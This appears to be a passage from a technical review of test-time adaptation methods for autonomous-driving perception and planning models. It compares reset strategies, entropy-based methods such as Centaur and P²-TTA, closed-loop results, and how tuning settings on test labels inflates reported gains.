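*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) and Lim and colleagues both object to resetting at fixed intervals, because accuracy drops after every reset and one interval can't suit all conditions. Lim and colleagues instead trigger a reset when the model's predictions concentrate on fewer classes than they have on average. They then restore only the layers nearest the output, or more layers if the concentration is severe. They tested this on ROID, a method that repeatedly averages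 the adapted model with the original. On the hardest streams, it raised ROID's accuracy from 12.5% to 22.2%, while resets at fixed intervals raised it to 15.4%.

When Lim and colleagues varied the length of each corruption at random, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy on a hard stream from 16.5% to 16.0%, while triggered resets raised it to 21.6%. The trigger can't distinguish a collapsing model from a road with only lorries on it, so it sometimes resets the model unnecessarily. Some of these resets still helped, because they interrupted updates based on lopsided predictions.

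### Remedies and their costs

Several methods restore the original weights only partly. CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step, and EATA's penalty keeps all of them near their original values. This slows adaptation. On the shorter ImageNet sequence, where collapse wasn't yet a problem, EATA scored 2 points lower than ETA, which has no penalty.

An averaged teacher, like the second copy of the model in CoTTA, smooths out the effect of any single bad update. It needs memory for another model and computing time for its predictions. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the model repeats frame after frame. CoTTA collapsed on the long streams and also declined on SHIFT-C.

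Filtering leaves out samples whose pseudo-labels look unreliable. Zhao and colleagues found that using confidence, the obvious criterion, can make the adapted model worse. Keeping only the most confident 30% of predictions raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 54.5% to 66.4%, but the adapted model's score fell from 30.4% to 29.4%. Even after they used the true labels to remove every remaining mistake, the confident set brought no gain, while an equal number of correct labels chosen at random brought the model close to supervised performance. The confident points were too unrepresentative to correct the model's weaknesses.

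Zhao and colleagues had more success with a filter that keeps a label when neighbouring laser points agree with it. The labels it kept were less accurate (60.8%) than those from the confidence filter, but the final score was better (30.8%).

Replay mixes stored training examples, with their labels, into each update, so the model also trains on conditions missing from its current input. It added 2.3 points to AR-TTA's score on corrupted photographs, but replay by itself gave no improvement on CLAD-C. The car must store part of the training data, which the supplier of a finished model may not release, and each update has more images to process.

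D3CTTA keeps a separate memory for each condition and makes no gradient updates:

1. It compares the normalisation statistics of the current scan with those of the previous one.
2. If they are similar, it goes on using the same memory.
3. If they differ, it looks for the closest condition it has met before and loads that memory.
4. If none is close enough, it starts a new memory.

The method detects changes in the weather on its own. By a rough measure, the conditions it detected matched the artificial disturbances 84% of the time. Separate memories added only 0.15 points in a single pass through seven disturbances, but the benefit grew to 0.43 points over 13 rounds of recurring disturbances. The full method still did worse than the frozen model on some disturbances. For example, on nuScenes scans with incomplete laser echoes, it scored 31.1%, while the frozen model scored 33.3%.

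*CodeMerge* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) saves copies of the weights during adaptation and merges five of them for each prediction. It selects the copies whose training frames differed most from the rest, as measured by the frozen model's features. Under severe motion blur, this gave a detection precision of 0.285, compared with 0.274 for five copies chosen at random and 0.248 for the five most recent. Recent copies have all adapted to much the same stretch of road, so merging them preserves little from earlier scenes.

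Yang and colleagues applied CodeMerge to SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, and adapted only the part of its detector that estimates object boxes. Averaged over eight disturbances, the planned path's L2 error fell from 0.79 to 0.73 metres and the collision rate fell by 6%. But the collision rate rose by 68% when cameras failed and by 37% when frames went missing, even though detection improved in both cases. CodeMerge needed about 30 GB of graphics memory and 7.6 hours for one run. MOS, which also merges saved copies of the model but runs each one on the new data first, needed about 39 GB and 10.4 hours.

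### Long stretches of one condition

These problems matter much less when conditions stay the same. Over an hour of steady fog at two frames per second, the invented planner's 20 weak frames would lower its average by only 0.04 points. If its updates remain stable, it learns nearly as much about fog in general as it could by adapting on the whole recording.

In *The Norm Must Go On*, Mirza, Micorek and colleagues measured how quickly adaptation can reduce error. Their online method, DUA, updates only the normalisation statistics, one image at a time, in progressively smaller steps. On small photographs with a single severe corruption at a time, the error fell from 49.2% to 36.4% after five images, 28.3% after 25 and 27.2% after 100, then levelled off. Recomputing the statistics offline from the complete test set gave an error of 32.9%. DUA therefore did better with 100 images than the offline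 method did with the full set, partly because it kept some of the training statistics.

The results hardly varied across 300 random orders of the images, and Mirza and colleagues conclude that order doesn't matter. That holds for shuffled images with the same corruption. A hundred consecutive frames from a car contain far less variety, so the method would probably need frames from a longer stretch of road.

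They also let a detector adapt to alternating clear and foggy versions of the KITTI driving dataset, with 100 images in each phase. In the first fog phase, its precision rose from 27.1% to 52.7%. When clear weather returned, precision started at 84.9%, below the original 90.7%, and recovered to 89.3%. In the second fog phase, precision started at 38.5%, so the detector had kept some of what it learned, but it reached only 48.3%. In the final clear phase, precision rose from 80.1% to 86.7%.

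The shrinking steps may explain the slower second recovery. They help the statistics settle when conditions are stable, but they make the model slow to react when the fog lifts. Methods that keep taking full steps have trouble settling even when conditions are stable. Under a single unchanging corruption, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined.

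## What adaptation has achieved in end-to-end driving, on recordings and in closed loop

Most of the experiments described so far adapted classifiers or detectors. Centaur, P²-TTA and EvoPSF adapt complete driving models and are evaluated on the path they plan. All three work online, so none of their gains come from frames the car would not yet have seen. Their results, mostly on recordings, show how much a planner can gain from a few seconds of unlabelled driving.

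### Centaur: fewer competing directions

Sima and colleagues built Centaur on Hydra-MDP, a planner that picks one of 8,192 candidate paths. Hydra-MDP predicts the five components of the PDM score for each candidate and combines them into a single score. Centaur adjusts the planner just before the planner picks a path, so that the high scores concentrate on one driving direction.

Minimising the entropy over all 8,192 candidates would have an unwanted effect. Many candidates are almost the same path, and the planner gives them almost the same score. If 500 similar paths lead straight ahead, a correct preference for driving straight spreads over all 500 and looks like indecision. Lowering the entropy would then push the planner away from driving straight. Centaur therefore measures indecision between directions:

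1. Draw 100 candidates at random, favouring those that score well on average over many scenes.
2. Choose five of them as anchors: the two that end farthest to the left and right, the two that end about half as far out, and the one that ends closest to straight ahead.
3. Assign each of the 100 candidates to the nearest anchor. This gives five clusters: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right.
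4. Add up the scores in each cluster and divide by the total, so that the five shares sum to 1.
5. Compute the entropy of the five shares and its gradient for the layers that score the candidates. The layers that process the camera and lidar data stay frozen.
6. Average the gradients from four past frames, take one step, and plan for the current frame.

In an invented example, the shares from left to right are 0.05, 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. Their entropy is 1.43, close to the maximum of ln 5, or 1.61, because neither driving forward nor bearing left has a clear lead. If adaptation changed the shares to 0.02, 0.15, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.03, the entropy would fall to 0.95. The update also weakens a single high score in a cluster of low ones. At a roundabout in the recordings, Hydra-MDP chose one such candidate, which turned left into oncoming traffic, while Centaur chose one that turned right.

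These are some of the results on navtest, NAVSIM's 12,146 test frames:

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP, frozen | 98.4 | 97.8 | 86.5 | 93.9 | 90.3 |
| Entropy over 100 candidates, no clusters | 99.3 | 98.5 | 85.7 | 97.1 | 91.8 |
| Centaur | 99.5 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 94.8 |

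Centaur closes about half of the gap between the frozen planner and the human driver. It keeps larger margins to other road users and makes slightly less progress. Using entropy without clusters yields 1.5 points of the 2.3-point gain. Navtest has no artificial fog or noise, and its recordings come from the same collection as the training data. The gain therefore shows that the update improves the planner's choices in fairly ordinary conditions, but it provides little evidence about recovery from unfamiliar ones.

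It is less clear that grouping the paths by direction matters. Sima and colleagues trained Centaur and its nearest variant, which groups paths by predicted score instead, three times each. Centaur averaged 92.10 (standard deviation 0.33) and the variant 91.87 (0.19). The difference of 0.23 is smaller than the standard deviation across Centaur's runs.

Centaur gained much more on navsafe, a set of 229 difficult frames that the researchers picked from navtest, partly based on where Hydra-MDP did badly. The overall score rose from 56.5 to 74.1. In bad weather (39 frames) it rose from 35.7 to 60.2, but in scenes that required yielding, for example to pedestrians (11 frames), it fell from 71.6 to 59.3. The overall scores don't match the averages of the category scores weighted by number of frames, which are 49.4 and 68.9, though the gain is similar.

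Centaur treats low entropy as a sign of a good plan. Sima and colleagues tested this by using entropy to predict failures, defined as frames with a PDM score of 0. A threshold at half the maximum entropy caught 62.8% of the failures but also flagged about a quarter of the other frames. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence of a good plan, and it is misleading when the planner is confident in a bad one. In one example, the planner assigned such high confidence to a poor path that the update did not change its choice.

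### P²-TTA: an old plan compared with the car's motion

P²-TTA, the method that Fang and colleagues published in November 2026, adds a second signal to entropy. At each frame it does the following:

1. Compute the average entropy of the model's perception outputs, such as its confidence that each detected object is a pedestrian.
2. Run the planner again on the previous frame and read off where it expected the car to be now. Square the distance between that point and the car's measured position.
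3. Add the two quantities and take one gradient step on selected normalisation parameters.
4. Limit how far each parameter may move from a running average of its recent values.
5. Repeat step 2 with the new parameters. If the squared distance has become smaller, keep the update. Otherwise, restore the old parameters.

Suppose the old plan put the car 4.6 metres ahead after half a second, but the car has moved 5.0 metres. The squared distance between the two positions is 0.16. The method keeps the update if the new parameters give 4.7 metres, which lowers the squared distance to 0.09, and discards it if they give 4.5 metres, which raises it to 0.25.

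On a recording, the measured motion is the human driver's. The car's position at frame 40 is therefore the correct answer for the first point of the plan made at frame 39, and the L2 error measures the distance of planned points from such positions. P²-TTA thus learns from some of the correct answers, shortly after the planner has made its predictions. The online rule allows this because a car always has a record of how it has moved. But if developers ran the same method over a whole test drive in advance, it would train on positions later used to score it, even if every label were removed from the dataset.

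The signal also changes when the model drives, because the measured motion then results from the model's own plans. If a plan leads towards the kerb and the car follows it, the motion matches the plan and step 2 finds no error.

An experiment on UniAD with severe image noise tested the two signals separately and together. With the limits and the acceptance test in place, the comparison with observed motion alone recovered 20.2% of the lost L2 accuracy but made collisions slightly more frequent. Entropy alone recovered only 1.4% of the lost L2 accuracy but removed 18.9% of the increase in collisions. Together they recovered 29.5% of the lost accuracy and removed 34.8% of the increase in collisions. Without the acceptance test, these figures fell to 21.5% and −1.5%, so the reduction in collisions depended on rejecting bad updates.

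### How much P²-TTA recovers

Fang and colleagues tested six models on nuScenes and reset them at the start of each scene. Averaged over the models, the recovery rates were:

| Disturbance | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| GPS and heading noise with motion blur | 22.0% | 30.4% |

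One model that had almost nothing to recover raises the L2 figure for noise, as the opening section explained. The 30.0% figure for collisions is more reliable, with individual models ranging from 12.5% to 45.5%. Their average collision rate fell from 1.37% to 1.06%, compared with 0.42% on clean images. The figure for fog is high mostly because the losses were small. Adaptation reduced ST-P3's error by 2 metres, but the other five models improved by only 1 to 4 centimetres.

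On NAVSIM, noise lowered the PDM scores of seven planners by 8.8 points on average, and adaptation restored about half a point, or 5.5% of the total loss. Averaging the planners' individual recovery rates gives a higher figure, 9.3%, because one planner, DriveVLA-W0, lost only one point and regained 0.3. Each NAVSIM test allows only one update, from three observations, before the planner must produce its plan.

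On clean nuScenes images, adaptation lowered the L2 error by 1.9% and the collision rate by 3.4%, averaged over five models.

The cross-city test used SparseDrive, trained only on Boston, where its L2 error was 0.61 metres. These are the results in three districts of Singapore:

| District | L2, frozen | L2, adapted | Recovery | Collisions, frozen | Collisions, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
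| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 9.9% | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 35.6% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21.3% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The recovery rate counts the whole difference from Boston as damage, although some of these streets may just be harder to drive. In every district, most of the extra error remains after adaptation. This is plausible because the change includes driving on the other side of the road, and the perception outputs contain little information about that, although the human driver's motion contains some.

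P²-TTA breaks down when the car's measured position is unreliable. Fang and colleagues added random errors to UniAD's position and heading and blurred its images:

| GPS error | Heading error | L2, frozen | L2, adapted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.5° | 1.62 m | 1.14 m | 70.4% |
| 0.5 m | 1° | 1.85 m | 1.19 m | 72.1% |
| 1 m | 2° | 1.68 m | 1.25 m | 57.5% |
| 2 m | 5° | 2.30 m | 2.25 m | 3.9% |
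| 4 m | 10° | 4.05 m | 4.06 m | −0.3% |

The method computes the car's motion from two measured positions. If each position has an independent error of 2 metres, the computed motion has an error of √2 × 2, or 2.8 metres. A car at 36 km/h moves only 5 metres between frames. The acceptance test cannot catch this error because it relies on the same measurement. Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption, since GPS errors on a real car often drift slowly and would largely cancel between two frames. Even in the worst case, adaptation nearly halved the collision rate, from 2.68% to 1.43%.

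### EvoPSF: learning from other road users

*EvoPSF* (Jin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also compares predictions with later observations, but for the road users around the car. The method updates only when the planner's entropy over its candidate paths exceeds a threshold. It selects the 35 objects that most influence the planner, measured by the network's attention weights, and compares their predicted and detected positions in the next frame. It ignores detections with a confidence of 0.5 or less.

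Adaptation improved SparseDrive only slightly. For a model trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, the L2 error fell from 0.89 to 0.86 metres and the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.18%. For one trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.18 metres and the collision rate from 0.38% to 0.34%. In artificial fog, the error fell from 1.606 to 1.598 metres. Without the confidence filter, adaptation did much worse than no adaptation in the Boston test, with an error of 1.13 metres and a collision rate of 0.55%.

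Jin and colleagues also tried minimising the planner's entropy directly, which did worse than the frozen model in every test. In snow, for instance, it raised the error from 1.62 to 1.74 metres. In Centaur, minimising entropy helped. Its use of clusters can't explain the difference, because minimising entropy without clusters also helped Hydra-MDP. The two studies used different planners, scores and conditions, so the cause remains open, and a developer can't assume that making a planner more decisive will improve it.

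### The first seconds in fog

Fang and colleagues divided the nuScenes scenes into blocks of five frames and measured the L2 recovery in each. At two frames per second, a block lasts 2.5 seconds:

| Frames | Seconds | UniAD | SparseDrive | DistillDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0–2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6–10 | 2.5–5 | 16.6% | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| 11–15 | 5–7.5 | 22.4% | 45.1% | 39.8% |
| 16–20 | 7.5–10 | 21.9% | 40.3% | 43.8% |
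| 21–25 | 10–12.5 | 23.0% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| 26–30 | 12.5–15 | 27.0% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| 31–35 | 15–17.5 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 50.8% |

Recovery in the first block is exactly zero for all three models. It is also zero without the limits and the acceptance test, so rejected updates can't be the reason. This looks more like a delay in the procedure than slow learning.

If a car enters a fog bank at 50 km/h and adaptation follows the same course as UniAD's did, the car drives the first 35 metres with the frozen planner. Over the next 35 metres, it gets about 60% of the improvement it will have later. A pedestrian who steps out in the first 2.5 seconds gains nothing from the method, however good its average over the scene. Adapting beforehand on other foggy drives could help during those first seconds.

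The early frames were also the hardest. UniAD's error with noise was 2.66 metres in the first block and between 1.29 and 1.43 metres afterwards. Part of this difference probably comes from the test, since a model that combines information over time has no past frames at the start of a recording, while a car driving into fog does. Real fog also tends to thicken over some distance, which gives the car time to adapt while visibility is still fair. Fang and colleagues imitated this by strengthening a contrast disturbance over ten frames and weakening it over the next ten, without a reset. Adaptation lowered the L2 error by 9.6% on average over five models.

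The start-up period also lowers the average improvement from online adaptation. UniAD's error fell by 0.095 metres on average over the 35 frames and by 0.133 metres in the last five. A planner that began the scene with the later improvement would have an average error about 0.04 metres lower than the online planner's, without having seen any of the test frames.

The length of the period depends on the method. On navtest, the frozen planner scored 90.3, while the variant of Centaur that groups paths by score reached 91.4 with one past frame and 91.8 with four. About three quarters of the four-frame gain was therefore available after half a second, although these results come from ordinary conditions.

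### States that no recording contains

When a planner adapts on a recorded drive, it receives only images taken from the human driver's positions and headings. Repeating the recording never shows it the images that would follow its own mistakes in closed loop.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for ordinary turns. It tested six published driving models on 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild real streets from recorded data, and the models passed 36% of the turns on average. Four of these models also have NAVSIM scores. On NAVSIM's turns, where a human driver had reached every test state, their plans succeeded in 86% to 95% of cases under a stricter rule.

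In turns that a model normally passed, Gao and colleagues then rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction, changing nothing else. When the rotation was in the direction to which each model was sensitive, one model failed 3 of 17 turns, another 5 of 27 and a third 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error rescued about half of the failed turns. The same correction in a random direction rescued almost none.

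Heading errors of this size come from the model's own driving, so neither pre-exposure nor held-out adaptation on human recordings exposes the planner to them. Both methods can still adapt a planner to the appearance of fog, and pre-exposure can also adapt it to a particular street. This helps in closed loop only if the planner can still use what it learned when the car is slightly out of position.

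Adding examples of wrong positions to the training data solves only part of the problem. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on data in which they had pushed the car off its line and labelled the way back. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without the new data. But when driving undisturbed, it passed no more turns than the other model on any of the three simulators.

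### BridgeSim: unfamiliar images and the wrong objective

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results into two parts, observation shift and objective mismatch. Observation shift means that the simulator's images differ from the training images, which degrades the planner's perception. Objective mismatch means that the planner is trained and scored on a different task from the one it performs in closed loop. Open-loop training and scoring cover a whole four-second plan, with other road users following fixed paths. In closed loop, the car may carry out only the first half second before it plans again, and traffic may react.

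They consider the mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop driving the larger problem. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once a simulated drive lasted longer than the four-second plan. Developers fine-tuned DiffusionDriveV2 for a better open-loop score, and it beats the original DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM. But in eight-second closed-loop drives with recorded traffic, it scored 29.8, while the original scored 43.3.

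Their remedy leaves the planner's weights alone. A separate network, the calibrator, converts image features from the simulator into features like those the planner learned from real cameras. A new scoring rule then chooses among the planner's candidate paths:

Q = R_k + γ^k × V(t+k) − γ^H × V(t+H)

R_k is the reward over the k steps the car takes before it plans again, H is the length of the full plan, V is the expected reward from a given time onwards, and γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. Subtracting the last term removes rewards beyond the end of the plan, where the estimate would be guesswork. To avoid switching plans at every step, the car keeps the rest of its old plan unless a new candidate scores higher over the same period.

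With traffic that reacts to the car, the driving scores out of 100 were:

| Planner | Frozen | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45.3 | 62.7 | 17.4 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 31.9 | 54.0 | 22.0 |
| RAP | 60.0 | 79.1 | 19.1 |

These gains were up to 22 points, which Zhao and colleagues report as up to 22%. DiffusionDriveV2 improved by 69% relative to its frozen score. The three gains were larger with recorded traffic and eight-second drives, between about 25 and 32 points.

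These gains are hard to compare with those of Centaur or P²-TTA, because the scoring rule needs more information. Zhao and colleagues assume that the car has an accurate map and data on the speeds and accelerations of other road users. The rule also rewards candidates according to an extended version of the PDM score, which is part of the benchmark's own driving score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using information about how the benchmark awards points.

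The calibrator's training data probably overlap with the main test set. To train the calibrator, Zhao and colleagues replayed all annotated NAVSIM frames in the simulator and paired each rendered image with the real one. The 421 scenarios in their main test set also come from NAVSIM, and they do not mention excluding those scenes from training. If they used all the frames, as they write, the calibrator was trained on real and simulated images of the test scenes. This would be pre-exposure, although the pairs contain no driving labels and show only views from the recorded path.

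Exposure can't explain the whole gain, because the planners also improved in 143 scenarios from nuScenes and 400 from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and neither dataset supplied training images for the calibrator. No one has measured how much exposure adds on the main test.

### Lao Siji: closer to the human path, more failures

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether more offline training on human recordings improves driving. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, to follow routes in the AlpaSim simulator. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from its route. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, up to a maximum of 1.

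During development, one version was trained for longer on human driving. It had the lowest open-loop error among comparable versions, but 18 more scenes ended in an at-fault collision or off the road, the largest increase among the variants that used human recordings in different ways. The overall score did not clearly change. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run, so the exact number is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason for caution about offline adaptation, because the extra training used correct labels and lowered the error that adaptation studies report.

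A comparison across models shows a similar disagreement:

| Model | Trained in AlpaSim | PDM score on NAVSIM | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | No | 93.7 | 0.349 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 0.331 |
| AutoVLA | No | 89.5 | 0.185 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 88.6 | 0.774 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 88.5 | 0.907 |
| openpilot, frozen | No | 82.0 | 0.377 |

The table shows that a difference of a few points on NAVSIM, which is the size of Centaur's gain, is a poor guide to which model will drive better in closed loop. It doesn't show that a high PDM score is worthless, because the two models with experience in the simulator had an obvious advantage there.

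Training on states the model itself had reached made the clearest difference. After offline training alone, the model scored 0.766. Gao and colleagues then let it drive in other simulated scenes, recorded where it went, and trained it to return to its lane, using a program with access to the map to supply the path. This raised the score to 0.908. The improvement was almost entirely in steering. Front collisions stayed at about 15 in 433 scenes, because avoiding them depended on openpilot's existing estimate of the vehicle ahead and a fixed rule for speed.

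### P²-TTA on ten closed-loop routes

Fang and colleagues also had five models drive ten Bench2Drive routes in the CARLA simulator, with severe noise in the images. They reported the highest-scoring configuration when they had tried several.

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Adapted | Gain | Recovery | Routes with a collision, noisy → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.34 | 38.74 | 43.74 | 5.00 | 30.1% | 7 → 7 |
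| TCP-traj | 54.56 | 52.14 | 56.01 | 3.87 | 159.9% | 7 → 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.57 | 40.56 | 45.28 | 4.72 | 11.3% | 8 → 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.42 | 50.01 | 59.34 | 9.33 | 39.9% | 7 → 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.00 | 68.63 | 74.24 | 5.61 | 27.6% | 4 → 3 |

The driving score rose for all five models, by 5.7 points on average. This is encouraging because the measured motion now comes from the model's own driving, which should be a less useful signal than the human's. Over the fifty drives, collisions occurred in 28 rather than 33, and successful drives rose from 12 to 15.

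TCP-traj's 160% is the unstable recovery rate from the opening section. Noise lowered the model's score by only 2.42 points, and adaptation then raised it by 3.87. The model therefore scored 1.45 points higher with noise and adaptation than it had on clean images, and those extra points can't be recovered damage. Chance is a likely explanation with so few routes. Under Bench2Drive's scoring, hitting one vehicle reduces the score of a completed route from 100 to 60, so avoiding one such collision adds 4 points to the average of ten routes, slightly more than TCP-traj's entire gain.

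The mean of the five recovery rates is 54%, but the models' total gain is only 27% of their total loss.

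## How test labels enter through settings, checkpoints and benchmark design

Test labels can raise a method's score even if the method never trains on them. Developers have to choose the learning rate, the number of steps per frame, the reset interval, the layers to adapt, the stopping point and the trained model to start from. If they run several versions on the test drives and keep the one that scores best, they have used the test labels, because computing the score requires them. In a simulator, recorded collisions and other infractions serve the same purpose as labels. Selecting versions this way can raise the scores of both online and offline methods.

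### The best of several equal configurations

Suppose a planner averages 78 over many sets of test drives, but on any one set it is equally likely to score 76 or 80. A team that tests one configuration expects 78. If it tests two equally good configurations and reports the higher score, the result is 76 only when both score 76, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected score is therefore 0.25 × 76 + 0.75 × 80 = 79. With four such configurations it is 79.75, although each still averages 78.

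If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and is independent between configurations, then

expected best score = true score + c(k) × σ

where c(k) depends only on the number of configurations, k:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(k) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.74 | 2.21 |

The team in an earlier example tried three learning rates with five numbers of passes, or 15 configurations. If their scores varied independently with σ = 2, the best would score about 3.5 points too high. The effect is smaller in practice because all 15 planners face the same drives, and easy traffic raises all their scores together. If they share three quarters of the variance, the independent part has a standard deviation of 1 and the selection effect is 1.7 points, so the team would report 79.7 instead of 78. The frozen planner has only one configuration,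 so its score has no selection effect, and the reported gain is 1.7 points too high.

Many passes give offline methods more to tune. If a team adapts for 15 passes at each of three learning rates and saves the model after every pass, three runs produce 45 candidates. Consecutive checkpoints are similar, so they amount to fewer than 45 independent tries. An online planner can't go back to an earlier checkpoint once it has issued its plans, although the team can rerun it with different settings. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) found that, for every model and method they studied, final performance depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of adaptation epochs.

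In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much choosing settings on the test data raises the test score in ordinary training, without adaptation. They trained 36,000 models on five classification tasks. In each run they drew 30 random configurations, picked one by validation score and one by test score, and compared the test scores of the two. Choosing on the test data added 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 1.26 to 2.81 on RTE, a text task with far fewer examples. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the average increase was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

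When every model had its settings chosen on the test data, only 2 of the 40 models overtook a competitor in the rankings. That number rose to 18 when one model had this advantage and its competitors did not. A tuned adaptation method has the same advantage when it is compared with a frozen planner.

Choosing a method's settings on one part of a dataset and scoring it on another removes the gain from settings that happen to suit the scored images, but the comparison is still uneven if only one method is tuned to that dataset. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) divides its images into five parts and scores its rule on each part with settings chosen on the other four. It leaves the baseline at its published setting. The paper describes this comparison as biased against its own rule, but only that rule had settings fitted to the dataset.

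### When the settings are far from equal

Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test data from the same source, so choosing settings on either one usually gave similar settings. A team that adapts a model to unfamiliar conditions has no labelled data from those conditions for choosing settings. If it uses the test labels, it can find out which settings work at all, and this can raise the test score far more than luck would.

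*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark of ten adaptation methods, and criticised such methods for being sensitive to their settings. Tuning is difficult partly because each update starts from the model as adapted to the previous batch. Extra steps can fit the model too closely to one batch and harm its predictions on the next. TTAB itself used test labels to choose settings, so its results show what each method could achieve, but not what a user without labels would get.

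Adaptation of newer models is also sensitive to settings. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tested methods for adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One method, TPT, reached 52.71% accuracy with a learning rate of 0.01 and 47.44% with 0.05. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers medical images, also reports high sensitivity to the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of layers adapted.

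TTAB also found that the benefit of adaptation depends heavily on the source checkpoint, the trained model from which adaptation starts. Suppose three checkpoints score 60, 64 and 62 when frozen, and 74, 72 and 73 after adaptation. A team that reports only the first can claim a gain of 14 points, but the average gain is 11, and the best adapted score is only 10 points above the best frozen score.

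### Choosing settings without labels

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much of the accuracy depends on test labels. They ran seven methods on five datasets, three times each. Most methods had eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, and SAR and EATA had eight further configurations. The researchers then chose among the configurations in several ways. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet-C, where the frozen model scored 18.0%:

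| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA | SAR | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 25.0 |
| 100 test labels | 30.3 | 32.3 | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy on images like the training data | 28.0 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 24.2 |
| Accuracy on another corrupted dataset | 31.1 | 14.6 | 28.7 | 23.9 |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 22.6 |
| Median configuration | 28.8 | 18.7 | 29.3 | 24.2 |

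When its settings are chosen using all the test labels, EATA doubles the frozen model's accuracy and beats Tent by 4.6 points. Its median configuration gains less than one point, and with settings chosen on another dataset, it does worse than the frozen model. The first row alone favors EATA, but Tent would be the safer choice without labels. MEMO varies least because it adapts to each image separately and then resets, but it is about ten times slower than the other methods.

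Choosing settings by entropy, as in the entropy row, is dangerous when the method itself minimises entropy, because a collapsed model also has low entropy. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf et al., 2022) shows entropy falling during adaptation while the model collapses at two of three learning rates. The collapse was visible only in accuracy, which requires labels to measure.

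Cygert and colleagues used all the test labels to choose the best settings for seven adaptation methods on DomainNet-126, which shows the same kinds of objects in different visual styles. Six of the seven methods still did worse than the frozen model.

Settings can also stop working when the test gets longer. On CIFAR100-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, Tent scored 59.6% with settings from another dataset and 60.2% with settings chosen using test labels. When the researchers repeated the test data ten times, the first score fell to 28.7%, while the second was 60.4%. A learning rate that works on 20-second scenes may therefore fail on an hour's drive, and a team that tunes on the long test would not notice this.

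### The reported configuration and loss weight in P²-TTA

Fang and colleagues say that for the ten closed-loop routes they reported the best-scoring P²-TTA configuration where they had several. They don't say how many configurations they had, and they give one unadapted noisy result per model for comparison.

All five models improved, which would be fairly strong evidence that adaptation helps if each had only one configuration. Suppose adaptation had no effect and all differences were independent noise. One adapted run would then beat the unadapted run half the time, and the probability that all five models improve would be 1 in 32, or 3%. With three configurations per model, the best would beat the unadapted run three quarters of the time, and the probability that all five improve would rise to 24%.

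The size of the gains is uncertain for the same reason. One avoided collision can add about 4 points to the ten-route average. If σ were also 4 points, choosing the best of three independent configurations would add 3.4 points, while the average reported gain is 5.7. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce this noise. Fang and colleagues say they averaged their results over three runs, but every success and collision rate in this table is a multiple of 10%, as a single drive on each of the ten routes would give.

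A separate experiment varied the weight of the motion comparison relative to perception entropy. It used UniAD with the most severe image noise, the same model and disturbance as in one row of the main results:

| Weight | L2 error | L2 recovery | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.38 m | – | 0.95% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 m | 22.7% | 0.72% |
| 0.3 | 1.27 m | 25.0% | 0.72% |
| 1 | 1.25 m | 29.5% | 0.72% |
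| 3 | 1.27 m | 25.0% | 0.82% |
| 10 | 1.32 m | 13.6% | 0.93% |

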